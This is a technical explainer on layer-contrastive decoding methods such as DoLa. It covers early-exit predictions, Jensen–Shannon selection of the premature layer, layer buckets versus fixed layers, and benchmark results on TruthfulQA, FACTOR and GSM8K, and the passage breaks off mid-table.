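# Choosing the early layer in layer-contrastive decoding, and the methods that followed DoLa

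## How contrasting two layers changes the next word

Layer-contrastive decoding chooses a language model's next word by comparing the model's final prediction with the one it would have made at an earlier layer, and favouring words whose probability rose in between. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models often produce. Most other remedies need further training, outside documents or several runs of the model. Layer-contrastive decoding leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters only the last step, choosing a word from the list of probabilities.

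*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, "Decoding by Contrasting Layers". On TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, the method raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four of Meta's LLaMA models. The result depends heavily on which earlier layer is used for the comparison, and much of the later work concerns that choice.

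### Reading a prediction before the last layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, the smallest LLaMA model in the DoLa experiments, has 32 layers, and LLaMA-65B has 80. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a linear map called the vocabulary head converts the hidden state at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the older and much smaller GPT-2 Medium, the head takes in 1,024 numbers and puts out 50,257. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Decoding is the rule for choosing a token from these probabilities. The simplest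 rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Nothing in the arithmetic prevents anyone from applying the vocabulary head sooner. The hidden state after layer 10 has as many entries as the hidden state after layer 32, so the same map accepts it and returns a full set of logits. This is early exit; researchers who study the insides of models know the same operation as the "logit lens". One might expect gibberish from it, since ordinary training fits the vocabulary head to the last layer's output only. That it often works has to do with how transformers, the architecture behind these models, pass information upward. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it to what came in, through what engineers call a residual connection:

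h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state that enters layer ℓ, and F(h(ℓ)) is that layer's update. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the final hidden state equals h(ℓ) plus the sum of the updates from layer ℓ onward. Early exit is equivalent to setting that sum to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. If those updates are small, or mostly reinforce what is already in h(ℓ), the early prediction will resemble the final one.

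Early exits are only partly readable, so they give only a rough measure of what the model would have predicted at layer 10. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top early-exit token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average early-exit distribution differed from the average final one by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a very small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. One reason early exits are hard to read is that later layers may add a roughly constant amount to the hidden state, which early exit leaves out. Another is that the way hidden states encode information drifts from layer to layer. *PruneCD* (2025) gives a case in which the early-exit distribution was almost flat, with a probability of around 0.00001 for each token. Even when the early-exit prediction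 looks sensible, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop out later, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, while information that the model does use downstream may never show up as a top-ranked token.

Researchers can read each layer's prediction more cleanly by fitting a small correction for that layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) did this for four open-weight models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens (words like "the" and "of") made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, against about a third at the last. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions. On average, function words and punctuation settled earlier than nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question took several tokens, the first token needed the most layers. So an early layer's prediction leans towards what is common in text generally,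 and much of what is specific to the question arrives later, which is the reason to contrast early and late layers.

### Subtracting the earlier prediction

Before DoLa, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used the same arithmetic in *Contrastive Decoding* to contrast a large "expert" model, such as OPT-13B, with a small "amateur" from the same family, such as OPT-125M. They scored each token by its log-probability under the expert minus its log-probability under the amateur. They mainly wanted to get rid of repetitive and wandering text, rather than improve factual accuracy. Because these faults are worse in small models, they reasoned that a continuation is more likely to be good if it has a high probability only under the large model. Human raters preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the likelier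 tokens.

Used alone, the log ratio can misrank tokens in two ways. It can overrate an implausible token, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In an example from Li and colleagues, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, and its score of 10.6 was higher than that of every sensible continuation. The log ratio can also underrate an obvious token when both models are confident in it. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, lower than that of some bad continuations.

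The plausibility constraint deals with both. It keeps a token only if the expert's probability for it is at least α times the probability of the expert's top token. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. "NetMessage" falls far below this threshold, and the ending of "unicorn" is chosen because no other token reaches it. With α at 0.1, whenever the top token's probability exceeds about 0.91, it is the only token kept, so the contrast has no influence on the choice.

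Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, moved the contrast inside a single model and called the method autocontrastive decoding. Their expert was the last of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, and their amateur was always layer 12. They trained a new output head for the middle layer while keeping the original weights frozen. On Wikipedia text, a measure of lexical diversity under greedy decoding rose from 0.21 to 0.75. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test that requires attention to a whole passage, rose from 0.43 to 0.55, above the 0.51 scored by a GPT-2 model four times as large. They also noted anecdotally that the method can increase hallucination. They said that finding the most appropriate layer "may not be trivial", and they did not try to optimise the choice.

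DoLa takes the score and the constraint from two-model contrastive decoding and gets the second prediction by early exit, with no extra head to train. The last layer, N, is the mature layer. An earlier layer, M, is the premature layer. Writing q_N(x) and q_M(x) for the probabilities that the two readings give to token x, the score is:

score(x) = log( q_N(x) / q_M(x) ), if q_N(x) is at least 0.1 times the largest value of q_N

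score(x) = −∞, otherwise

A softmax over these scores yields the new probabilities. Since exponentiating a log ratio gives back the ratio, each surviving token ends up with a probability proportional to q_N(x) / q_M(x). Once a token has passed the constraint, the mature layer's probability for it counts only relative to the premature layer's, so a token to which the mature layer gives 0.05 can beat one to which it gives 0.45. If the premature layer spreads its probability evenly, dividing by it leaves the mature layer's relative probabilities unchanged, which is why the flat early exits described in *PruneCD* are a problem.

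When measuring the probability of a fixed answer, Chuang and colleagues replace −∞ with −1000, because one excluded token would otherwise give the whole answer zero probability. When the model writes freely, they penalize repeated tokens, because they noticed that the contrast sometimes led to repeated sentences, especially in long reasoning.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about the capital of Washington State. "Seattle", a plausible but wrong answer, has a similar probability at every layer. "Olympia", the correct answer, becomes more probable in the upper layers, so dividing the final probabilities by those from an earlier layer raises its score relative to "Seattle". Chuang and colleagues interpret the rise as factual knowledge entering late. It is unclear whether contrast reveals stored facts or only amplifies late shifts in probability, and *The Alignment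 Paradox* (2026) reports no meaningful net gain from it on errors that models made with confidence.

### One final prediction, two earlier layers

An example shows how much the result depends on the choice of premature layer. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Washington State is", and its last layer gives the wrong city a slightly higher probability than the right one. The table gives made-up probabilities for the last layer and two candidate premature layers, A and B, along with the resulting log ratios.

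| Token | Final layer | Layer A | Log ratio with A | Layer B | Log ratio with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| All other tokens | 0.15 | 0.50 | excluded | 0.42 | excluded |

The plausibility threshold is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. We assume the remaining 0.15 of the final layer's probability is spread so thinly that no other token reaches this threshold, so only the two cities remain candidates. Without contrast, greedy decoding picks Seattle.

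With layer A as the premature layer, Seattle's probability stays the same between A and the final layer while Olympia's grows eightfold, so Olympia ranks first, with a probability of about 0.89 after the softmax. With layer B, Olympia's probability is already close to its final level while Seattle's more than doubles between B and the final layer, so Seattle ranks first with about 0.68, a larger margin than it had before the contrast. The model, the prompt and the final layer's prediction are identical in both cases, so the different answers come only from the choice of premature layer.

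Layer B also shows a weakness of the method, since the subtraction penalises a correct answer that emerges early. The score measures a rise in probability, and a rise is evidence of truth only if, at the premature layer, the right answer has yet to appear and the wrong one has already peaked. DoLa looks for such a layer at every token by choosing, from a preselected range, the layer whose prediction diverges most from the final prediction.

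### The tests

Layer-contrastive decoding requires access to the hidden states of intermediate layers and the vocabulary head. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface do not normally provide these, so researchers study the method on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. As recently as July 2026, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tested DoLa and variants of it on the original LLaMA models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. The method slows decoding only slightly because the early exits come from the same pass through the network. Chuang and colleagues measured an increase in decoding time of between 1% and 8%.

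Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to catch falsehoods that are common in human text, which a model may reproduce more faithfully as it gets better at imitating that text. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100 reference answers, although some of those disagreements were probably the checker's own mistakes.

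In the multiple-choice form, the model writes nothing. The experimenter computes the probability that the model gives to each reference answer and derives three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single designated true answer gets the highest probability. Chuang and colleagues describe it as a winner-takes-all measure that fluctuates more than the other two.
- MC2 admits several true answers per question. It is their total probability, normalised over all the true and false answers.
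- MC3 also admits several true answers, without the normalisation. In the usual implementation it is the share of a question's true answers that each score above every false one.

Definitions vary somewhat between papers, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), for instance, describes MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones, which is a different quantity.

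In the open-ended form, the model writes a short answer, and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. The second judgement is necessary because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. When Chuang and colleagues tried two-model contrastive decoding on LLaMA-33B, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur, 81.5% of the answers were truthful, but the model declined to comment on 62.7% of the questions. With DoLa, 56.4% of the answers were truthful, but the combined truth-times-information score was 49.1%, compared with 36.7% for the two-model method. These combined scores may have been calculated differently. The 36.7% equals the product of the two average scores, while DoLa's 49.1% is lower than the corresponding product (52.1%) and looks more like the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. If so, the comparison unfairly favours the two-model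 method.

FACTOR tests longer text. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) took passages from a corpus, kept one real sentence as the true continuation, and had a language model write three false variants with small edits, such as changing 1985 to 1987. The tested model answers correctly if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, so guessing would score 25%. DoLa's experiments use the Wikipedia set, with 2,994 examples, and the news set, with 1,036. Because the average covers whole sentences, most of the tokens in a FACTOR score don't state facts. Facts make up a much larger share of TruthfulQA's short answers, and this difference affects which layers work best.

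StrategyQA and GSM8K test reasoning. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that depend on several unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems. In both, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the score is the share of correct final answers. These tests also help detect side effects, since a method that improves accuracy on isolated facts could still damage reasoning. In the DoLa experiments, two-model contrast cut LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K from 51.2% to 44.0%, while DoLa raised it to 54.0%. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa made almost no difference (10.8% before, 10.5% after).

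## Picking the early layer by Jensen–Shannon divergence

DoLa uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to find the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

### The formula and the procedure

JSD starts from a simpler measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and R over the same tokens, it is:

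KL(P ‖ R) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / R(x) )

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, and it grows as P puts probability on tokens that R considers unlikely. As a distance it has two drawbacks. KL(P ‖ R) and KL(R ‖ P) usually differ, and either can become enormous if one distribution gives almost nothing to a token that the other favours. JSD avoids both by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Writing q_N for the final layer's distribution and q_j for that of candidate layer j:

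r(x) = ½ ( q_N(x) + q_j(x) )

JSD(q_N, q_j) = ½ KL(q_N ‖ r) + ½ KL(q_j ‖ r)

M = the layer j in the candidate set with the largest JSD(q_N, q_j)

r(x) is always at least half of q_N(x) and at least half of q_j(x), so no ratio inside the logarithms exceeds 2. JSD therefore lies between 0 and ln 2, about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

In the invented Seattle and Olympia example, the final layer gives Seattle 0.45, Olympia 0.40 and all other tokens 0.15, and layer A gives them 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. If all the other tokens count as a single outcome, the two layers average 0.45, 0.225 and 0.325. The KL divergence from this average is 0.114 for the final layer and 0.140 for layer A, so the JSD is 0.127. Seattle contributes nothing to it, because both layers give Seattle the same probability. The JSD for layer B is 0.058, so the rule chooses A, and decoding picks Olympia, the right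 answer.

In full, the procedure for each token is as follows:

1. The model processes the text so far, and the program keeps the hidden state at the last position from every candidate layer.
2. Early exit turns each of these hidden states into a distribution over the next token.
3. The program computes the JSD between each candidate's distribution and the final one.
4. The candidate with the largest JSD becomes the premature layer, and the program contrasts the final layer with it.
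5. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and returns to step 1, where the next token may get a different premature layer.

Most of the extra time goes into steps 2 and 3, because each candidate layer needs its own pass through the vocabulary head. Chuang and colleagues save some of that time by considering only even-numbered layers, counting the word vectors that enter the first layer as layer 0. They measured a 6% slowdown on LLaMA-7B, while Sakai and colleagues measured 24% on the same model.

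When the version of DoLa distributed by Hugging Face processes several prompts together, it averages the divergences over the batch and uses one premature layer for all the prompts. The choice of layer is therefore less specific to each token, and a prompt's answer can depend on which other prompts are in the batch.

### Why the farthest layer

When Chuang and colleagues first published DoLa in September 2023, they explained briefly that they took the layer with the highest divergence to maximise the difference between the two layers. In a later version, they tied the rule to facts, reasoning that if the model's output changes a great deal after a certain layer, the model is more likely to have added factual knowledge that the earlier layers lacked.

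DoLa drew this idea from a heat map. Asked who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year, LLaMA-7B correctly answered that it was Wole Soyinka, in 1986. For each token of the answer, DoLa computed the JSD between the final layer and every even-numbered layer from 0 to 30. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the JSD was still very high in the upper layers, so the model was changing its prediction until shortly before the final layer. The JSD became very small from the middle layers onward for function words such as "was" and "to", and also for "first Nigerian" and "Nobel Prize", which the model could copy from the question. The model therefore seems to change its prediction late when it has to supply information itself, rather than whenever it produces a name.

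This pattern comes from a single question, but it is plausible and fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that function words settle early. It is less clear that the selection rule follows from the pattern. Chuang and colleagues say that the premature layer should contain "plausible but less factual" information, and in a conference poster they describe the aim as contrasting the layers before and after a radical change. But JSD does not measure whether an early prediction is plausible, and the layer whose prediction diverges most from the final layer's need not be the one just before the change.

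A second heat map, in *PruneCD*, covers the even-numbered layers from 16 to 30 of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one example, the model has to say to whom Helen Keller dedicated her autobiography, and it answers "Alexander Graham Bell". For the token "Bell", the distance in the figure's units declines gradually from 17.70 at layer 16 to 9.98 at layer 24, then drops to 0.00 at layer 26. The abrupt change comes after layer 24, but the rule chooses layer 16 because the distance is greatest there.

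The same example makes it unclear what the size of the distance measures. "Alexander" is the hard token because it begins the answer, and once the model has written "Alexander Graham", "Bell" takes little recall. At layer 30, the distances agree with the first heat map, with 0.63 for "Alexander" and 0.00 for "Bell". At layer 16, where the rule makes its choice, the order is reversed, with 5.55 for "Alexander" and 17.70 for "Bell". This is probably because the distance between a nearly flat early prediction and the final prediction depends mostly on how confident the final prediction is, and models are most confident about easy tokens.

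### Which layers the rule picks

Chuang and colleagues also checked the pattern on a larger sample by running LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset with labelled names of people, places, organisations and other entities. For each token, they recorded which of the 16 even-numbered layers was farthest from the final one. The table groups their results.

| Farthest layer | Entity tokens | Non-entity tokens |
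|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 35.56% | 75.55% |
| 2 to 20 | 6.82% | 2.84% |
| 22 to 28 | 32.21% | 8.66% |
| 30 | 25.40% | 12.98% |

For most ordinary words, the prediction is farthest from its final form at the very bottom of the network, while for more than half of the entity tokens it is farthest in the last third. Layer 30, just before the end, can be farther from the final prediction than the word vectors are if it gives a high probability to one token and the final layer gives a high probability to another, because two confident predictions that conflict have a JSD close to the maximum.

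With all layers available, the rule mostly selects layer 0 or one of the late layers, and hardly ever layers 2 to 20. Layer 0 is an odd layer to contrast with because its prediction cannot depend on the question. It holds only the vector of the latest token, before any layer has combined it with the rest of the text.

Chuang and colleagues add a caveat about these figures, which they obtained by teacher forcing. They fed the model the real sentence one token at a time, regardless of what it would have written itself, and sorted the results by the token that actually came next. Suppose the text so far is "He flew to", the model expects "the", and the next word is "Paris". The choice of layer reflects a prediction of "the" but is counted in the entity column. Such mismatches occur in both directions and would tend to make the two columns look more alike, so the true difference may be larger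 than the table shows. Chuang and colleagues note that labelling the model's own output by hand would be more accurate but would take more work.

In normal use, DoLa selects the early layer from a bucket, a contiguous range that the experimenter sets beforehand, such as layers 16 to 31 of 32. Sakai and colleagues found that, with this bucket, the rule selected layer 16, the shallowest candidate, in over 80% of cases for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. *PruneCD* reports an even stronger pattern for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same test. The rule consistently selected layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the layers, and layer 0 when they were the lower half.

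The rule should show some preference for the bottom of the bucket, since early exit from a lower layer leaves out more updates. But the preference is stronger in Sakai and colleagues' results than the CoNLL figures suggest. On CoNLL, a layer above 16 was the farthest of all candidates for 59% of entity tokens and 22% of the others. That layer would also be the farthest within the upper bucket, so the rule could have chosen layer 16 there for at most 41% of entity tokens and 78% of the others. The texts are different and the programs may be too, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

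On these figures, the rule is close to static selection because it picks the same layer at least four times out of five, and a fixed layer chosen on validation data sometimes scores higher. The remaining cases could still matter more than their number suggests if they are the tokens that carry the facts, and the CoNLL results give some reason to think they are. However, *PruneCD* reports that in its examples from TruthfulQA and from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the rule chose layer 16 whether or not the token was related to a fact. I think the layer is mostly determined beforehand, when someone decides where the bucket begins.

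### When the farthest layer is unreadable

In the invented example, the rule chose the helpful layer A over the unhelpful layer B. Suppose there is also a third candidate, layer C, whose hidden state the vocabulary head cannot turn into a meaningful prediction. Layer C gives each city a probability of 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.98 over the rest of the vocabulary.

| Layer | Seattle | Olympia | All other tokens | JSD from final | Choice after contrast |
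|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | – | – |
| A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.127 | Olympia |
| B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.058 | Seattle |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.424 | Seattle |

Layer C's divergence from the final prediction is more than three times layer A's, so the rule chooses C. Dividing the final layer's probabilities by C's gives ratios of 45 for Seattle and 40 for Olympia. After the softmax these become 0.53 and 0.47, the same proportions as in the final layer, so the contrast has no effect and Seattle, the wrong answer, still ranks first.

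This failure is fairly mild because C gives the two cities the same probability. If C instead gave Seattle 0.002 and Olympia 0.018, its JSD would be almost the same, at 0.428, but Seattle would now win with a probability of 0.91. If those two values were swapped, the JSD would be 0.427 and Olympia would win with 0.89. A meaningless difference between two tiny probabilities decides the answer, and the plausibility constraint cannot prevent this because it uses only the final layer's probabilities.

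Layers much like C exist in practice. *PruneCD* reports that DoLa's early exits had an average entropy of 11.75 over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A perfectly even distribution over that model's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76, so these early predictions contained almost no information.

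Some of the flatness that *PruneCD* describes in early-layer distributions may come from the software rather than from the layers themselves. *PruneCD* used Hugging Face's implementation of DoLa for its generation tests. LLaMA models rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before applying the vocabulary head, but the Hugging Face code applies the head to earlier hidden states without this step. Hidden states tend to grow as each layer adds to them, so an early one is small and, without rescaling, produces small logits and a flat distribution.

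The same Hugging Face code also departs from the textbook formula. It computes KL(r ‖ q_N) and KL(r ‖ q_j), with the average first, whereas JSD uses KL(q_N ‖ r) and KL(q_j ‖ r). This reversed version has no upper limit, and it heavily weights tokens to which one of the two layers assigns almost no probability. A flat early layer scores especially high because it spreads its probability over thousands of tokens that have almost none in the final layer. For layers A, B and C, the reversed formula yields 0.160, 0.062 and 0.744. The ranking is the same, but the gap between C and A is larger, and C's score is above the maximum for a true JSD. I have not seen a comparison of the two formulas on real models.

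An early layer can also make coherent predictions and still diverge from the final layer for reasons unrelated to facts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, found that DoLa works poorly on non-English tasks because the early exit and the final output can be in different languages. If an early layer favours "Germany" and the final layer favours "Deutschland", JSD counts this as a disagreement, although the fact is the same. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) applies the JSD rule to T5, an older encoder-decoder model, and cautions that T5's intermediate layers may not yield coherent predictions when passed through the vocabulary head.

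One possible remedy is to measure the distance over fewer tokens. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) uses the JSD rule on a personality test with seven permitted answers, and computes the divergence over those seven instead of the whole vocabulary. Counting only the two cities would help in the invented example. With their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, the distance is 0.090 for A, 0.017 for B and less than 0.001 for C, so the rule chooses A. This would not help with the noisy versions of C. The version that gives Seattle 0.002 and Olympia 0.018 would have a distance of 0.115, so the rule would again choose C over A.

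DoLa guards against this by restricting the candidate layers to a bucket. If layer C lies in the lower half of the network and A and B lie in the upper half, a bucket covering only the upper half excludes C, and Olympia wins. A fair defense of the rule is that it was never meant to search the whole network, and that a bucket chosen on validation data should leave out ranges where the early exits are useless. DoLa also excludes layer 0 for a model whose word vectors also serve as its vocabulary head.

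This reply works only if the unreadable layers are grouped together outside the chosen range. Within the range, the rule still picks the layer whose prediction diverges most from the final layer's, so a single unreadable layer at the lower edge is enough to make it fail. The nearly uniform prediction in *PruneCD*'s worked example came from an upper-half bucket, the range that was supposed to be safe. In several of Chuang and colleagues' own tests, the lowest bucket, which includes layer 0, did best on validation data.

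## Layer buckets and fixed layers

An experimenter has to choose the candidate layers before DoLa can apply the Jensen–Shannon rule. Chuang and colleagues divided each LLaMA model into two to four buckets of layers, with more buckets for the deeper models, and used validation data to find the best bucket for each task. They kept only the even-numbered layers, so each bucket has eight candidates in LLaMA-7B and ten in the larger models.

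### How validation picks a bucket

| Model | Layers | Buckets | Best for TruthfulQA | Best for FACTOR and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 0–15, 16–31 | 16–31 | 0–15 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | 0–19, 20–39 | 20–39 | 0–19 |
| LLaMA-33B | 60 | 0–19, 20–39, 40–59 | 40–59 | 0–19 |
| LLaMA-65B | 80 | 0–19, 20–39, 40–59, 60–79 | 60–79 | 0–19 |

For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Chuang and colleagues used two-fold validation. They split the questions into two halves, found the bucket with the highest MC3 on one half, measured its scores on the other, and swapped the halves. For FACTOR, they used the news and Wikipedia sets as the two halves. For GSM8K and StrategyQA, they picked the bucket using a random tenth of GSM8K's training problems. Vicuna QA, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots, has no validation data, so they reused the bucket from GSM8K.

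At all four model sizes, the top bucket did best on TruthfulQA and the bottom bucket did best on FACTOR and GSM8K. The best bucket was the same in both halves of the data and was never one of the middle buckets in the two larger models.

Chuang and colleagues attribute the split to answer length. Contrasting with high layers works better for key facts, which make up much of TruthfulQA's short answers. Most words in FACTOR's long sentences don't need such a contrast, so a low layer suits the sentence as a whole. They add that on reasoning tasks, subtracting the lower layers' predictions does little damage to the model's reasoning because those layers lack reasoning ability.

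This explanation is reasonable, but the benchmarks differ in more than length, and low layers can also help with short answers. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) tested DoLa on three sets of short factual questions in *SLED*, which introduced a rival method that contrasts the final layer with all the earlier ones. With candidate layers from the lower half of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, DoLa raised the share of exactly correct answers from 21.8% to 23.5% on Natural Questions, from 19.6% to 20.4% on HotpotQA and from 44.4% to 45.2% on TriviaQA. They did not report results for the upper half, which might have been better still.

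With the bottom bucket, DoLa probably subtracts layer 0's predictions most of the time. In the CoNLL results, when the farthest layer was one of layers 0 to 14, it was layer 0 for 87% of entity tokens and 97% of the others. *PruneCD* reports the same pattern in a newer model. Since layer 0 holds only the latest token's word vector, the contrast on FACTOR and GSM8K may mostly lower the scores of words that this one token suggests, rather than the score of a plausible but less factual answer.

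The best bucket can depend on the selection rule as well as the task. When Sakai and colleagues kept the buckets but replaced the rule with one based on attention, the middle bucket did best in validation for LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA. In other models the bucket may hardly matter. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried four buckets in each of ten models and found that the choice had little effect on whether DoLa helped.

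### A fixed layer instead of the rule

If the rule picks the lowest layer of its bucket at least four times out of five, an experimenter could use one layer throughout instead. Chuang and colleagues call this fixed-layer version DoLa-static. They tried each early layer on validation data and kept the best-scoring one. This takes 16 to 40 runs, depending on the model's depth, whereas choosing a bucket takes two to four.

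The table compares the two versions, with the fixed layer's score first in each cell and the score of ordinary, dynamic DoLa second.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC2 | TruthfulQA MC3 | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 68.3 / 63.8 | 40.0 / 32.1 | 62.5 / 62.0 | 62.7 / 62.2 | 62.8 / 64.1 | 10.2 / 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 66.9 / 64.9 | 38.4 / 34.8 | 63.6 / 62.5 | 65.8 / 66.2 | 67.4 / 67.6 | 19.5 / 18.0 |
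| LLaMA-33B | 61.9 / 62.3 | 33.7 / 34.0 | 66.2 / 65.4 | 71.3 / 70.3 | 70.2 / 72.1 | 33.7 / 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 / 64.6 | 35.7 / 34.3 | 67.5 / 66.2 | 73.5 / 72.4 | 72.1 / 72.9 | 51.8 / 54.0 |

The fixed layer's largest gain over the rule is on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, where it scores 7.9 points higher on MC3. Selecting on either half of the data gives layer 30 for LLaMA-7B and layer 38 for LLaMA-13B, in each case the last candidate before the end of the network. The rule tends to select layers toward the start of the bucket.

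This result counts against the idea that the farthest layer is the best one to subtract. Layer 30 gave the best scores, even though it is usually among the closest because only two layers of updates separate it from the end. However, DoLa computes its TruthfulQA scores without the final softmax, which may favour some layers for reasons unrelated to facts.

The results are less clear for the larger models. For LLaMA-33B, the best fixed layer was 50 on one half of TruthfulQA and 38 on the other. For LLaMA-65B, it was 36 on one half and 72 on the other. The rule scored slightly higher than these fixed layers on MC2 at both sizes, but on MC3 it scored higher at 33B and lower at 65B. Since the best layer varies this much between halves of the same test, a search over 30 or 40 layers may be overfitting to the validation questions.

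On FACTOR, the fixed layer beat the rule in seven of eight comparisons, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. Half a point on the news set is about five of its 1,036 examples. Even so, these results count against one of Chuang and colleagues' main arguments for the rule, that the best fixed layer is sensitive to the data and so has to be chosen on validation data of the same kind as the test data. In two-fold validation on FACTOR, the layer used for the Wikipedia set is chosen on the news set, and vice versa. The selected layers ranged from 2 to 10 and often differed between the two sets, but they still transferred well enough that they usually beat the rule.

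The rule did better than the fixed layer on reasoning, at every model size on StrategyQA and at every size except LLaMA-13B on GSM8K. StrategyQA partly tests transfer, because the fixed layer was chosen on arithmetic problems. The bucket was chosen on the same problems, but a choice among two to four wide ranges should transfer to a new task more easily than a choice of one exact layer. GSM8K is therefore the fairer comparison, and there the rule scored 1.8 points higher at 33B and 2.2 points higher at 65B.

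Chuang and colleagues also show that the best fixed layer can differ between samples of the same dataset. On one random tenth of GSM8K's training problems, layer 10 was the best premature layer for LLaMA-7B and even beat DoLa's selection rule. On a second random tenth, layer 2 was best and layer 10 did worse. Ordinary DoLa with the bottom bucket came close to the best fixed layer on both samples.

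The DoLa paper takes this as evidence that the rule is more robust, but the experiment is too small to show much. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so each sample holds about 750, and LLaMA-7B solves roughly one in ten. At that rate, chance can easily move a score by a point, which may be enough to reorder layers that are equally good. The rule may also be steady because it picks layer 0 for nearly every token, which would make it close to a fixed layer that nobody had to select from a noisy sample.

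*Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* (2026) made a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It tested DoLa's rule with low, high and all layers as candidates, and found that a dynamic rule based on attention beat all three. The attention-based rule also beat most fixed layers, though apparently not every one. So a well-chosen fixed layer is a strong competitor there too, and a new selection rule needs to beat both it and DoLa.

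### Random layers, layer 0 and the whole network

To check whether the rule matters, Chuang and colleagues replaced it with random selection on FACTOR. With LLaMA-13B, random selection scored 53.8% on the news set and 54.8% on the Wikipedia set, compared with 61.1% and 62.6% for plain decoding. It also fell below plain decoding at 33B and 65B. At 7B it beat plain decoding, with 60.0% against 58.3% on news and 59.6% against 58.6% on Wikipedia, but Chuang and colleagues describe random selection as worse than the baseline without mentioning this exception. DoLa beat random selection in every comparison.

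The random-selection control in DoLa shows that some layers are harmful and that switching between layers at random is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that selection by JSD is essential, as the paper concludes. The four sentences in a FACTOR question are nearly identical, but with random selection the same word may be contrasted with layer 2 in one sentence and layer 14 in the next, which adds differences between the sentences that are unrelated to their content. A fixed layer avoids this noise without using JSD, and it usually beat JSD selection on the same benchmark. A more informative control would draw one random layer per question and use it for all four sentences.

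Two other controls, both on TruthfulQA, change the candidate set. One always uses layer 0 as the premature layer, and the other applies the selection rule to all even-numbered early layers. Each cell gives MC2 followed by MC3.

| Model | Plain decoding | Layer 0 only | All even layers | Top bucket (DoLa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 / 19.2 | 61.7 / 30.1 | 63.9 / 31.2 | 63.8 / 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 / 20.8 | 62.3 / 30.2 | 62.3 / 31.0 | 64.9 / 34.8 |
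| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 / 24.2 | 61.1 / 31.1 | 61.5 / 30.7 | 62.3 / 34.0 |
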